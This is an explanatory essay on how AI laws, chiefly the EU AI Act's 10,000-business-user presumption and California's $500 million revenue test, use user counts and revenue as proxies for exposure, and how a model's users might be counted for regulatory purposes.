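# User-count and revenue thresholds in AI laws as measures of exposure

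## What a legal threshold does and what exposure means

Several recent laws place their heaviest duties on a small group of artificial intelligence (AI) developers, chosen partly by user count or revenue. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission to move a model into a stricter class for models that pose "systemic risk". In deciding, the Commission considers, among other things, whether the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, applies most of its duties only to developers of very large models who also take in more than $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act will use the same two tests from January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois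 also has a frontier-AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers alongside California's and New York's.

EU officials count a company's business customers and California officials look at its revenue, both to identify AI that could do large-scale damage. It is odd that either number would help, since a harmless product can have thousands of business customers and make its seller rich.

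A general-purpose AI model, as defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many other products. Some developers keep the model on their own computers and sell access through an API, a connection through which other software sends requests. Others publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. The AI Act's 68 definitions do not include one for agents, but the Commission says in its guidance on agents that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a systemic-risk model.

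Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^26, the threshold in the California and New York laws. The EU's threshold is 10^25. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run would cost roughly $70 million at 10^26 operations and $7 million at 10^25, assuming rental prices they call optimistic.

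### Four kinds of threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. A regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives those above the value more scrutiny than those below.

Legal thresholds can spare small firms for different reasons. Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties because the paperwork would burden them too much. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, banks with $250 billion or more in assets face extra supervision because the failure of one could hurt everybody else. The text of SB 53 includes the reason for its $500 million test. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page quotes the statute's aim of identifying "well-resourced frontier developers",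 which refers to their ability to carry duties and doesn't imply that richer developers build more dangerous models.

Bommasani and colleagues sort the quantities a lawmaker might use into four families.

Developer-level properties are facts about the company, such as its head count or revenue. The $500 million revenue test is an example, and the Fair Labor Standards Act has a similar test outside AI.

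Cost-level properties describe what it took to build a model. Training compute is by far the most common in AI policy, though SB 1047 would have added a threshold of $100 million in training cost. The report compares these properties to the emissions thresholds in the Clean Air Act, which requires plants to have a permit once they emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. The comparison is loose because emissions are closer to a harm than to an expense.

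Testing the model itself measures model-level properties, such as how well it finds software vulnerabilities. US product-safety law takes the same approach when laboratories test children's products for lead, which is limited to 100 parts per million.

Impact-level properties, such as the number of business users, describe what happens after a model is released. The closest parallel outside AI is the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a competition law for large online platforms, which also sets a threshold of 10,000 business users. Bommasani and colleagues add that impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount. A model that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets housing affects people's lives more than one that drafts birthday cards, even if both are used equally often.

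Their default advice is to choose the family that fits the law's purpose. A lawmaker who wants to shield startups can reasonably use head count or revenue. One who fears misuse of a particular capability should look at test results, and one who fears disruption across society should look at impact. By that standard, a user count suits a law about large-scale disruption and a revenue threshold suits an exemption for small firms, although the same report warns against customary company-size tests in AI. A reader or regulator can go wrong by treating a number chosen for one purpose as evidence for another.

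### Three practical tests

A quantity can fit a threshold's purpose and still be too hard to administer. Bommasani and colleagues therefore ask when the quantity becomes known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the measurement.

Some duties, such as handling training data carefully, have to start before a model is finished. A developer can estimate training compute while drawing up the budget, before training starts, but it learns its number of users only after release. If a user-count threshold triggers those duties, they will apply too late to be of much use.

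Measuring a quantity for a threshold requires both obtaining the data and agreeing on what to count. Heim and Koessler rate training compute as easy to measure but note that no standard method exists. They would count only the large initial training run, while the California statute also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler rate the number of users as easy to measure too. That seems right for a service with accounts and logins, but less so for an open-weight model, because Bommasani and colleagues observe that its developer may have no information about who uses it.

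In support of outside checks, Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether the rules covered them. They warn of widespread "null compliance", in which companies conclude that they are out of scope and do nothing.

| Quantity | When the developer knows it | How easily someone can measure it | Whether outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
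| Training compute | As an estimate before training; as a calculation afterwards | Easy to calculate, but laws and researchers disagree on which training stages to include | Often, because firms that rent out computing power can monitor its use |
| Users | After release, or at best as a forecast shortly before | Easy where users hold accounts with the developer; hard for open-weight models | In part, since the developer usually holds the records |
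| Revenue | After the year's accounts close | Ordinary accounting, once it is clear which affiliates to include | Readily for companies that publish accounts; otherwise only with access to private books |

The first two rows follow Heim and Koessler, and Bommasani and colleagues. Heim and Koessler do not include revenue among the eleven metrics they compare, so the third row is an inference from the California test, which uses revenue from the previous calendar year. This is practical because a developer planning a release in March already knows whether last year's revenue exceeded the threshold.

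By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must take into account the same three considerations: whether developers can tell early if the law covers them, whether the determination is simple, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it.

In its comments on a draft of the California report, LawAI, a legal research institute, said that a threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable, and that it should also correlate with the risk or benefit that the policy addresses. Revenue meets the first three criteria fairly well, but a threshold can meet all three and still be useless if it is unrelated to that risk or benefit.

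### Exposure as one part of expected harm

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but the definition doesn't specify the unit of exposure for that probability. Aviation regulators have to specify one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An airline fleet at that limit, flying ten million hours a year, can expect one such failure a century. A hundred such fleets can expect one a year because they fly more hours in total, even though each aircraft is just as safe.

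Exposure is the name for this second ingredient: how many people, organisations or systems a hazard can touch, and how often. For an AI product, a simple version of the arithmetic is

expected harm = chance of harm per use × number of uses × severity of each harm.

The middle term, the number of uses, is the number of users multiplied by how often each one uses the product. A user count gives only the first of these factors, and it doesn't measure the other terms.

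A product with far more users can cause far less harm, as two hypothetical products show. The first is a translation tool that 20,000 businesses each use 1,000 times a year, or 20 million uses in total. One use in a million goes wrong and costs €100, so the tool causes an expected 20 mishaps and €2,000 of harm a year. The second is an agent that pays invoices for 200 businesses, also 1,000 times a year each, or 200,000 uses in total. One use in ten thousand misdirects a payment and costs €50,000, so the agent also causes an expected 20 mishaps a year, but €1 million of harm. The translation tool has 100 times as many business users and causes one five-hundredth of the expected harm, yet a threshold of 10,000 business users would cover only the tool.

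Expected harm per use, the chance of harm times its severity, is €0.0001 for the tool and €5 for the agent, which is 50,000 times as much. The tool is used only a hundred times as much as the agent, so a count ranks them in the wrong order. When the more widely used product does less harm per use, a count ranks two products correctly only if the gap in use is larger than the gap in harm per use. A count works well when harm per use is about equal, and it works best for one product over time. If the payment agent grows from 200 customers to 2,000 and nothing else changes, its expected harm grows tenfold.

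Regulators could estimate the whole product instead of relying on user counts, and Koessler and colleagues agree in principle that a limit on risk itself would be ideal. They advise against relying on one for now because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. The technology is new and has many uses, and a company that must stay under a limit has a motive to produce low estimates. A regulator who knows the number of users but not the harm per use has some reason to look at widely used models first. That reason is weaker if popular models are also safer per use. More capable models attract more users and more reliance, which raises the stakes when they fail, but they may also fail less often. Heim and Koessler say that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

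They distinguish between kinds of harm by how informative a user count is. The count correlates with accidents, because every use is another chance for something to go wrong. The link to misuse is weaker. Suppose one user in a million would use a model for a serious attack, and a single attacker is enough. The chance of at least one attacker is about 1% among 10,000 users, 63% among a million, and nearly 100% among ten million. Further growth adds attackers but barely changes the chance of having at least one. In their view, the count may be no guide at all to harm from a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend, or to harm before release, such as when thieves steal a model that has no customers yet.

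Revenue is a less direct measure of exposure than a user count because it is not one of the factors multiplied to calculate exposure. It rises with use only to the extent that people pay for that use, and at similar prices.

### Trigger, condition and factor

How much any of this matters depends on how a law uses the number. The number can be a trigger, which puts any model or company that exceeds it in the stricter class. It can be a condition, which has an effect only if another test is also met. Or it can be a factor, which a regulator weighs with other evidence.

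The European Union's Digital Markets Act contains all three, and uses the number of business users as both a condition and a factor. The Commission presumes that a platform company is a "gatekeeper" if it has high turnover or market value, offers the same service in at least three member states, and has had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users for three years running. The 10,000 business users are a condition, because reaching that number doesn't create the presumption unless the company also meets the other tests. The complete set of tests is a trigger, because a company that meets it must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission must then designate it within 45 working days unless the company makes an exceptional case against the presumption. If a platform has only 9,000 business users, the Commission can still designate it after a fuller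 inquiry, in which the number of business users is a factor alongside things like switching costs and control of data.

AI laws use different numbers as triggers, conditions and factors. Training compute is the trigger in the EU, since under *Article 51* of the AI Act a model above the compute threshold is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk class. Revenue is a condition in California and New York, where it counts only if the developer has also passed 10^26 operations. The number of business users is a factor in the EU, where it appears in one of the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes the resulting decision as "an overall assessment".

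A trigger tends to catch too much because meeting one number is enough, while a condition tends to catch too little because failing one test is enough to escape. A factor leaves room for judgment, but makes it hard for a developer to work out beforehand where it stands. Heim and Koessler suggest that the weight given to a number should match its quality. A crude proxy for risk should lead only to low-cost, provisional duties, such as notifying the regulator or running further tests, and costly measures should wait for better evidence. On that view, the EU relies less on its user count than California does on its revenue figure, because the Commission can weigh a misleading count against six other criteria. In California, a frontier developer with gross revenue of exactly $500 million is not a large frontier developer, regardless of what its model can do.

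## How the EU AI Act uses business users

A model can fall into the AI Act's systemic-risk class in two ways. The first is based on the model's capabilities, with training compute as a proxy. The second is a decision by the European Commission, and the number of business users matters only for that decision.

Providers, the companies that put a model on the market under their own name, generally have to document a general-purpose model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, they must also evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure it against cyberattack. According to Wilson Sonsini's law-firm alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up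 to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million.

### The capability route

Under point (a) of Article 51, a model belongs in the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Benchmarks and other technical tests can establish that it does. The Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

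Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, the total includes the computing used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, as well as the main training run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for the main run, 1.5 × 10^24 for synthetic data and 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which passes the threshold even though no single activity does.

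The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* page shows that this period can start before training ends, because it runs from when the developer knows that the model will meet the condition. The developer may argue in its notification that this model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The burden of persuasion is on the developer throughout, so the model stays in the class if the Commission finds the argument too weak.

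### The designation route

Point (b) of Article 51 covers models with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in point (a). These models enter the class only if the Commission designates them, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts.

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks only if its model has high-impact capabilities or the law presumes that it does. Signing up a 10,000th business customer does not trigger this duty. The Digital Markets Act is stricter on this point because it requires platform companies to report themselves. Under the AI Act, the Commission has to learn about a model's customers some other way, most obviously by using its new power to request information.

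Designation has no fixed end date. After six months, a provider may ask the European Commission to reassess, giving objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation after reassessment, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Suppose the Commission designates a model on March 1, when it has 12,000 business users, and half of them leave in May. The provider can't ask for reassessment until September, and the fall below 10,000 would not automatically end the designation, because the Commission would reassess the model against all the criteria.

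Annex XIII of the EU AI Act contains seven of them, and the Commission must take all seven into account:

- (a) the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model acquires in training;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes;
- (c) training compute, or related estimates such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
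- (d) the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to;
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach;
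- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The first five criteria concern the model and its training, while (f) and (g) concern how widely people and businesses use it. The annex assigns no weights, so the Commission could designate a model with few customers because of its test results, such as a small, efficient model that performs like a much larger one but was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

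### What 10,000 business users establish

Point (f) is the only one of the seven criteria with a numerical threshold. If a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU, the law presumes that the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach. It does not presume that the model poses systemic risk, which the Commission must decide after also considering the other six criteria.

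The Act also uses the word "presumed" for the compute threshold, so the two are easy to confuse, but their effects differ. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations that has 300 business customers in the EU is in the systemic-risk class, and subject to its duties, unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. If tests have not shown high-impact capabilities, a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations that has 40,000 business customers is outside the class, and not subject to those duties, unless the Commission acts.

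The wording of point (f) also makes a high count more likely. The test is whether the provider has made the model "available" to a business, which is easier to meet than a test of whether the business uses it. If a software company added a model to an office package that 12,000 registered EU businesses already buy, point (f), read literally, would count all 12,000, even if only 3,000 ever opened the feature. Unlike the Digital Markets Act, point (f) doesn't require the count to stay above the threshold for several years.

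As in the Digital Markets Act, the Commission may still find that a model with fewer than 10,000 business users has high reach. Article 52's procedure for arguing that a model is an exception covers only the capability route, so it doesn't apply to a developer that wants to contest the presumption in point (f). That developer would presumably make its argument to the Commission before designation, or to the EU courts afterwards.

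Point (g), on end-users, has no number. A chatbot with 40 million registered consumers and 2,000 business customers therefore gets no presumption from either figure, although the Commission must consider both. One possible reason for the difference is that business customers are often distributors. A company that builds a model into its own product may pass it on to thousands of people who never register with the model's developer. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that one registered API user can stand for many actual users. The study, written by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, proposes counting the people who interact with a model directly.

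### The source and size of the number

The AI Act's threshold of 10,000 business users may well come from the Digital Markets Act, which is two years older, uses the same number, and also requires the businesses to be established in the EU. But 10,000 is a round number, so it could have been chosen independently.

Even if lawmakers did borrow the number from the Digital Markets Act, they left behind most of its context. There, it is one of several tests that a company must meet together, and it helps identify companies that stand between businesses and their customers. A platform with 10,000 sellers and 45 million shoppers can set terms that the sellers have to accept. The provider of an AI model with 10,000 business customers doesn't necessarily have that power, since those customers may be able to switch quickly to a rival model. The reasons for treating 10,000 as a sign of market power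 therefore don't automatically justify treating it as a sign of risk.

The European Commission estimated that its proposal to extend small-business benefits to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the EU definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, would help another 8,250 companies. Selling a model to all of them would still leave a developer short of 10,000 business users. But small mid-caps are a small share of EU companies. Most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and most of those are micro or small enterprises, so a developer that lets any business sign up online has far more potential customers.

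The number of business users is a poor measure of how many people a model reaches, because a business can be any size. Ten thousand self-employed designers count as 10,000 business users, while 500 companies that each give the model to 10,000 employees count as only 500 and create no presumption, even though they give it to five million people. Röttger and colleagues expect that a threshold based on individual people would probably be in the millions. By comparison, a threshold of 10,000 businesses looks low for a model sold to sole traders and high for one sold only to multinationals.

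### Autonomy and tools

For AI agents, point (e) may matter more than either user count. The European Commission cites it in its published FAQ to support the view that autonomy and tool use "can be decisive". An agent that can operate a company's email and bank accounts might therefore draw attention to its underlying model even with only a few dozen customers.

That answer provides only limited support. The Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage", and an answer on a web page doesn't bind a court. "Can be decisive" also leaves open how much autonomy is enough, and point (e) has no equivalent of the 10,000 figure, so a developer can't tell in advance when greater autonomy will change the decision.

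The Commission treats an agent as an AI system that typically contains at least one general-purpose model, and systemic-risk status applies to the model. If a five-person firm builds a bookkeeping agent on a large developer's model and sells it, designating the model would place the extra duties on the model's provider. The firm would not take on those duties merely by selling the agent.

The bookkeeping firm, rather than the large developer, may connect the model to a bank account, so "the tools it has access to" can change after release without any change to the model itself. Lawmakers seem to have anticipated something like this. In Recital 111, they wrote that the full range of a model's capabilities might become clearer after release or once deployers interact with it. This is a good reason to have a designation route, because a finished model's compute total is the same whether it can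 only answer questions or can also move money.

### Whether reach alone is enough

It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a widely used model as posing systemic risk if the model is far from the technological frontier. For example, an older chat model that took 3 × 10^23 operations to train might be outperformed by many newer models, but be cheap and used by 60,000 EU businesses in their customer-service software. The Act can be read to mean that such a model can pose systemic risk through its reach, or that it can't because systemic risk requires high-impact capabilities.

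The case for reach as a separate ground starts with Article 51, which refers to "capabilities or an impact". If a model always needed frontier capabilities to qualify, it is hard to see why lawmakers added "or an impact". Recital 111 also uses "or", describing a model as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". It would also be strange to include points (f) and (g) in the annex if use could never affect a model's classification.

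The case against starts with the definition of systemic risk that the European Commission has to apply. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights. On this reading, reach can make a risk from such capabilities systemic, but it can't substitute for the capabilities. The old customer-service model has no high-impact capabilities, so it would not pose a systemic risk.

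Recital 111 gives the reach reading limited support. The sentence that contains "or significant impact" opens with the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Recitals also cannot override a law's binding provisions, although EU courts use them to interpret it.

Supporters of the capability reading can also give points (f) and (g) a function. Suppose two models are equally capable and both fall just short of the compute threshold, but one has 50 business customers and the other has 50,000. The Commission could reasonably start with the second. Reach would then help the Commission choose among capable models, though this is a smaller role than recital 111 seems to describe.

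The phrase "an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)" is hard to explain under the capability reading, because point (a) mentions only capabilities. Perhaps the phrase means an impact as large as one would expect from a frontier model. Some less capable models would then qualify, but they would need much more than a large number of customers.

Röttger and colleagues argue that the Act allows the Commission to take reach into account. They are concerned about political influence, because a chat model affects what its users read and frames subjects for them. A slight political lean may have a trivial effect on one person, but across millions of conversations it could shift public opinion, even if the model isn't advanced. They think reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so these harms are probably less severe than those people fear from frontier capabilities. They also think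 such harms are almost certainly happening already.

This is a good argument for a law that covers reach, but it is less complete as an interpretation of the existing law. Their legal section quotes Article 3(65) in support but does not address the words that tie systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. They propose reach as only one criterion among several, and they acknowledge that a criterion based on reach alone would bring in more providers with weaker models, could dilute the Act's attention to frontier risks, and would require the regulator to have expertise in social harms as well as technical ones.

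The extra duties may not suit such harms well either. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that providers can follow to comply with the Act. The four main risk types in that draft all came from frontier capabilities, while risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination were on a secondary list. Some of the measures, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, do little about bias, but others are general enough to help. For example, a provider that has to write a report on its model's risks could test for political bias and include the results.

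On balance, the definition makes a designation based on reach alone hard to defend, though the words "or an impact" give it some support. A designation would be much easier to defend for a model that took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, scored close to the best models on benchmarks and had 30,000 business users. The Commission could designate that model under either reading. If it designated the old customer-service model, the provider would have a serious argument to take to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

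### Designations and amendments so far

The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a list or announced any designation under Annex XIII, for reach or any other reason. Some websites claim that it has designated particular models, but they cite no Commission decision. ChatGPT was designated under a different EU law.

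The class of systemic-risk models may still have members. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), written by a lawyer who represents model providers, reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Those models could have entered the class by the capability route, which needs no designation. The European Commission says that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and that the AI Office had been receiving information from providers since 2025.

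Clearer rules on designation were not a priority for 2026. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal Commission document had moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down the list of planned rules. The Commission can still designate a model without these criteria, but it would have to decide for that model what "reach" means and who counts as a registered business user, with the affected company contesting each answer.

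The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 and did not change the user threshold. It postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems but did not amend Article 3(65), Article 51, Article 52 or Annex XIII. It also added "Agentic AI" to a new list of technology codes, which organisations use when they apply for authority to assess high-risk systems, but this addition does not affect whether a model poses systemic risk.

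The Commission can change the number without another package like this, because Article 52 empowers it to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. It could plausibly use that power to raise the threshold from 10,000 to 100,000, or to define a registered business user. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would then have three months to object, which could be extended by three more. The Omnibus restated this power, which runs for five years from August 1, 2024, and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension.

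## How a model's users can be counted

The AI Act requires the Commission to consider the numbers of registered business users and registered end-users, but does not specify how to count them. The study by Röttger and colleagues gives a detailed method. The study came from a pool of 15 outside experts that the Joint Research Centre assembled to advise on which models the Act's rules should cover, and it has no legal force.

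The four researchers count only people who interact with the model directly, by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot or a programmer who sends requests through an API, but not someone who reads an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter.

### The harm behind the count

This definition suits the researchers' main concern, the gradual influence of biased answers. The bias may be political, but a model might also fall back on gender stereotypes when it writes stories, treat American customs as normal everywhere, or mislead people about climate change. These harms can arise in ordinary use without an attacker, so developers need different methods to find them than they use to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

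If slanted answers changed the vote of one user in a thousand, a model with 10,000 users would change ten votes, and one with five million would change 5,000, which could decide a close regional election. Röttger and colleagues don't offer the user count as a guide to the dangers of frontier capabilities.

Each model's users are counted separately because the Act regulates specific models. A stronger reason is that the harm depends on how many people use the same model. Five million people who consult one model all get the same lean, but some of that influence would cancel out if they spread their questions over ten models that lean in different directions.

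The count leaves out some effects of AI, such as disruption of the labour market and unequal access to AI tools, because they don't depend on any one model. The researchers also set aside use in critical settings such as hospitals, power grids and banks, which they describe as another way of thinking about reach. If 300 doctors use a model to decide which of 500,000 patients to see first, the method counts only the doctors as users.

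The count leaves out indirect exposure because nearly every internet user comes across AI output somewhere, so including it would do little to distinguish one major model from another. But the exclusion removes part of the influence that the count is supposed to track. If one editor uses a slanted model to write articles for two million readers, the slant reaches all of them, but the count rises by one. The method also assumes that nobody can see what users ask, so a person who wants a soup recipe counts as much as one who wants advice on how to vote.

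### What each provider reports

In the study, a "provider" is whoever makes a model available for people to use, even if another company developed it. This is broader than the Act's meaning, and it includes resellers, app companies and employers that run a model for their own staff. The procedure has five steps:

1. Each provider checks whether it has enough users, across all its general-purpose models, to have to report at all.
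2. For each model, it counts the registered users of its websites and apps who sent more than N requests during a period T.
3. If people can use the model without an account, it counts the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) that sent more than N requests in that period.
4. If it sells access through an API, it counts the customers who sent more than N requests that way.
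5. It reports these figures every month, and the authority adds up all the providers' reports for each model.

The study assumes that providers know which of their models are general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

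For APIs, Röttger and colleagues count customers rather than keys or requests. They don't count keys, the codes that software uses to identify itself, because one customer can create many and a key isn't tied to a particular model. They don't count requests because one customer can send millions, so the total would measure activity instead of users. An AI agent that works all day for one account holder therefore adds no more to the customer count than a person who sends a few questions.

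The researchers leave N and T open, though they suggest that N should be higher than one, to exclude people who try a model once, and that a month is a sensible period. The choice can change the count greatly. Suppose three million people use an app in a month: 600,000 send one request, 900,000 send between two and ten, and 1.5 million send more than ten. The app has 2.4 million users if we count everyone who sends more than one request, but 1.5 million if we count only those who send more than ten, so it would exceed a threshold of two million only under the first definition.

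The counting period matters most for products that people use occasionally. If 600,000 people each use a tax assistant in just one month, spread evenly over the year, it has 50,000 monthly users and 600,000 yearly users. A monthly count is reasonable for measuring gradual influence, which presumably depends on repeated use, but it would leave out most of the people who use the assistant during the year.

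Counting IP addresses can overstate or understate the number of users. A person who switches between home Wi-Fi and a mobile network can count as two users, while an office of 200 people that shares one address can count as one. Virtual private networks, which route traffic through another location, can make a user in Paris appear to be in New York. The study calls this count only slightly noisier than the count of registered users. That may be right for a total across the EU, but the IP address count would be less reliable for a service used mainly by office workers.

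Unregistered users also raise a legal difficulty, because both counts in Annex XIII refer to "registered" users. On a literal reading, neither count would include people whom a provider knows only by IP address. The Commission could still treat them as evidence of the model's reach in general.

### Two thresholds and the Act's 10,000

Röttger and colleagues propose two thresholds. The first would require a provider to report if it had enough users across all its general-purpose models. They expect a plausible figure to be in the thousands, which would bring in hundreds of providers. The second would make reach relevant to a model's systemic risk only if that model had many more users, counted across all providers, and they suggest a figure in the millions.

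They don't choose exact figures because hardly any public data exist, especially for the EU alone. They expect a few providers to serve most users and many others to serve few each, with the same pattern among models. They propose starting the reporting several months before fixing the thresholds. The authority could then adjust the reporting threshold until it captured, say, 90% of users or the 100 largest providers.

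The authority would find it hard to know when the reports had reached 90%, because it would have no figures from providers below the threshold. It could ask a random sample of these small providers for their numbers, to check whether they together account for as little of the total as the researchers expect.

The threshold for relevance is far from the Act's 10,000 business users. Ten thousand businesses would amount to a million users only if an average of 100 people per business used the model, and businesses vary too much in size for a fixed conversion from businesses to people.

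The reporting threshold is closer to 10,000 but has a different purpose. A reseller with 8,000 users might have to submit a monthly file even if no one suspects that its models pose a systemic risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer offers a model through its own chat app, which has three million users in the EU. A reseller with 8,000 customer accounts sells access to the model through an API. One of those accounts belongs to a company whose homework app has 1.2 million users. An employer runs the model on its intranet for 40,000 staff. Each of these users makes more than N requests in the month, and all four organisations exceed the reporting threshold.

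| Who reports | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Registered users of the chat app | 3,000,000 |
| Reseller | API accounts | 8,000 |
| Homework app company | Registered users of the app | 1,200,000 |
| Employer | Staff who use the model on the intranet | 40,000 |
| Total | | 4,248,000 |

An authority that looked only at API accounts would count 8,000 users. If each of the 7,999 accounts other than the homework company's belongs to one person, the API serves 1,207,999 people, about 150 times as many. Röttger and colleagues accept that API counts can be far too low, so they also want reports from the companies that build apps on an API. If the homework company didn't report, perhaps because it didn't think of itself as a provider of AI models, the total would fall to 3,048,000.

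The full total contains some double counting. The reseller's figure includes the homework company's API account, although the company reports its users separately, and this adds one to the total. People who use the model in more than one place are also counted more than once. If 300,000 homework users and 30,000 of the employer's staff also use the chat app, and nobody is in both groups, the model has 3,917,999 separate users and the total is about 8% too high.

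The researchers think the effect of double counting would probably be negligible, but they have no data on it. It is certainly negligible for the API account. For people who use several services, whether it is negligible depends on how close the total is to the threshold. With a threshold of four million, the model in the example would cross it only because some people were counted twice. To remove the overlap, companies would have to match their customer lists, which seems too great an intrusion on privacy for an 8% correction. An authority could instead treat totals near the threshold with caution.

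The model might not reach the threshold for the presumption in Annex XIII, even with nearly four million users, because it has no more than about 8,000 registered business users if the chat app has only private customers.

Splitting a model into versions could distort the count further. The study treats a particular release, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, as the model to count. If a developer divided six million users equally among four slightly different versions, each would have 1.5 million, below a threshold of two million. Counting the versions separately would make little sense for measuring exposure to bias, since they are likely to share much the same lean. An authority could avoid the problem by adding up the users of closely related versions.

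### Downloads, surveys and revenue

A regulator could more cheaply use public information, such as download counts from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, or mentions on social media. Röttger and colleagues reject these measures as too far removed from use. A company can serve a million people with a model it downloaded once, and some people download a model several times without ever running it. A regulator also needs to know when a model's number of users falls back below a threshold, but a running total of downloads never falls. Download figures don't exist for models that developers keep on their own servers, and anyone can inflate the number of mentions.

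Surveys would not require providers' cooperation. The researchers object that many people know they use ChatGPT but not which model answers them, and that the authority would have to question a large, representative sample across the EU every month or so. These are good reasons not to base the count on surveys, but an occasional survey could be a useful check, because it counts each person once, however many services they use, and can include people who run models at home. If providers reported 40 million users for a family of models and a survey suggested 25 million, the authority would have reason to look for double counting.

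The researchers also considered using a provider's revenue or number of employees to decide who must report. They prefer user numbers because a small company can serve many people. The homework app in the example might be free and have a staff of four, but it would still account for more than a quarter of the model's users.

### Models that people run themselves

Under this method, a company that offers an open-weight model through a website or an API, or runs one for its staff, has to report the model's users as it would for any other model. The study leaves out only individuals who run a model exclusively for themselves. Its researchers doubt there are enough of them to matter when the threshold is in the millions, and consider it impractical to make individuals report.

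A larger gap may come from organisations below the reporting threshold. An open-weight model might have 2.5 million EU users, with 900,000 using public chat services, 1.2 million working at 600 companies that each run the model for 2,000 employees, and 400,000 running it at home. If providers must report once they have 5,000 users, the authority learns about the 900,000 chat service users and misses the other 1.6 million. With a threshold of 1,000 users, it would also learn about the 1.2 million employees, but it would have to find the 600 companies and handle 600 more reports every month. The model's developer may not know who those companies are.

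Models built into phones and laptops are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which developers can use to document a general-purpose model, lists "device-specific applications or firmware" as an example of a distribution channel. A phone maker could put a model on ten million phones and never receive users' requests, because the model runs on the phone itself. The phone maker looks like a provider under the study's definition, but it can't count users who send more than N requests unless the phones send it usage data. It could report the number of phones sold, which is closer to the Act's concept of making a model available than to the study's concept of direct use.

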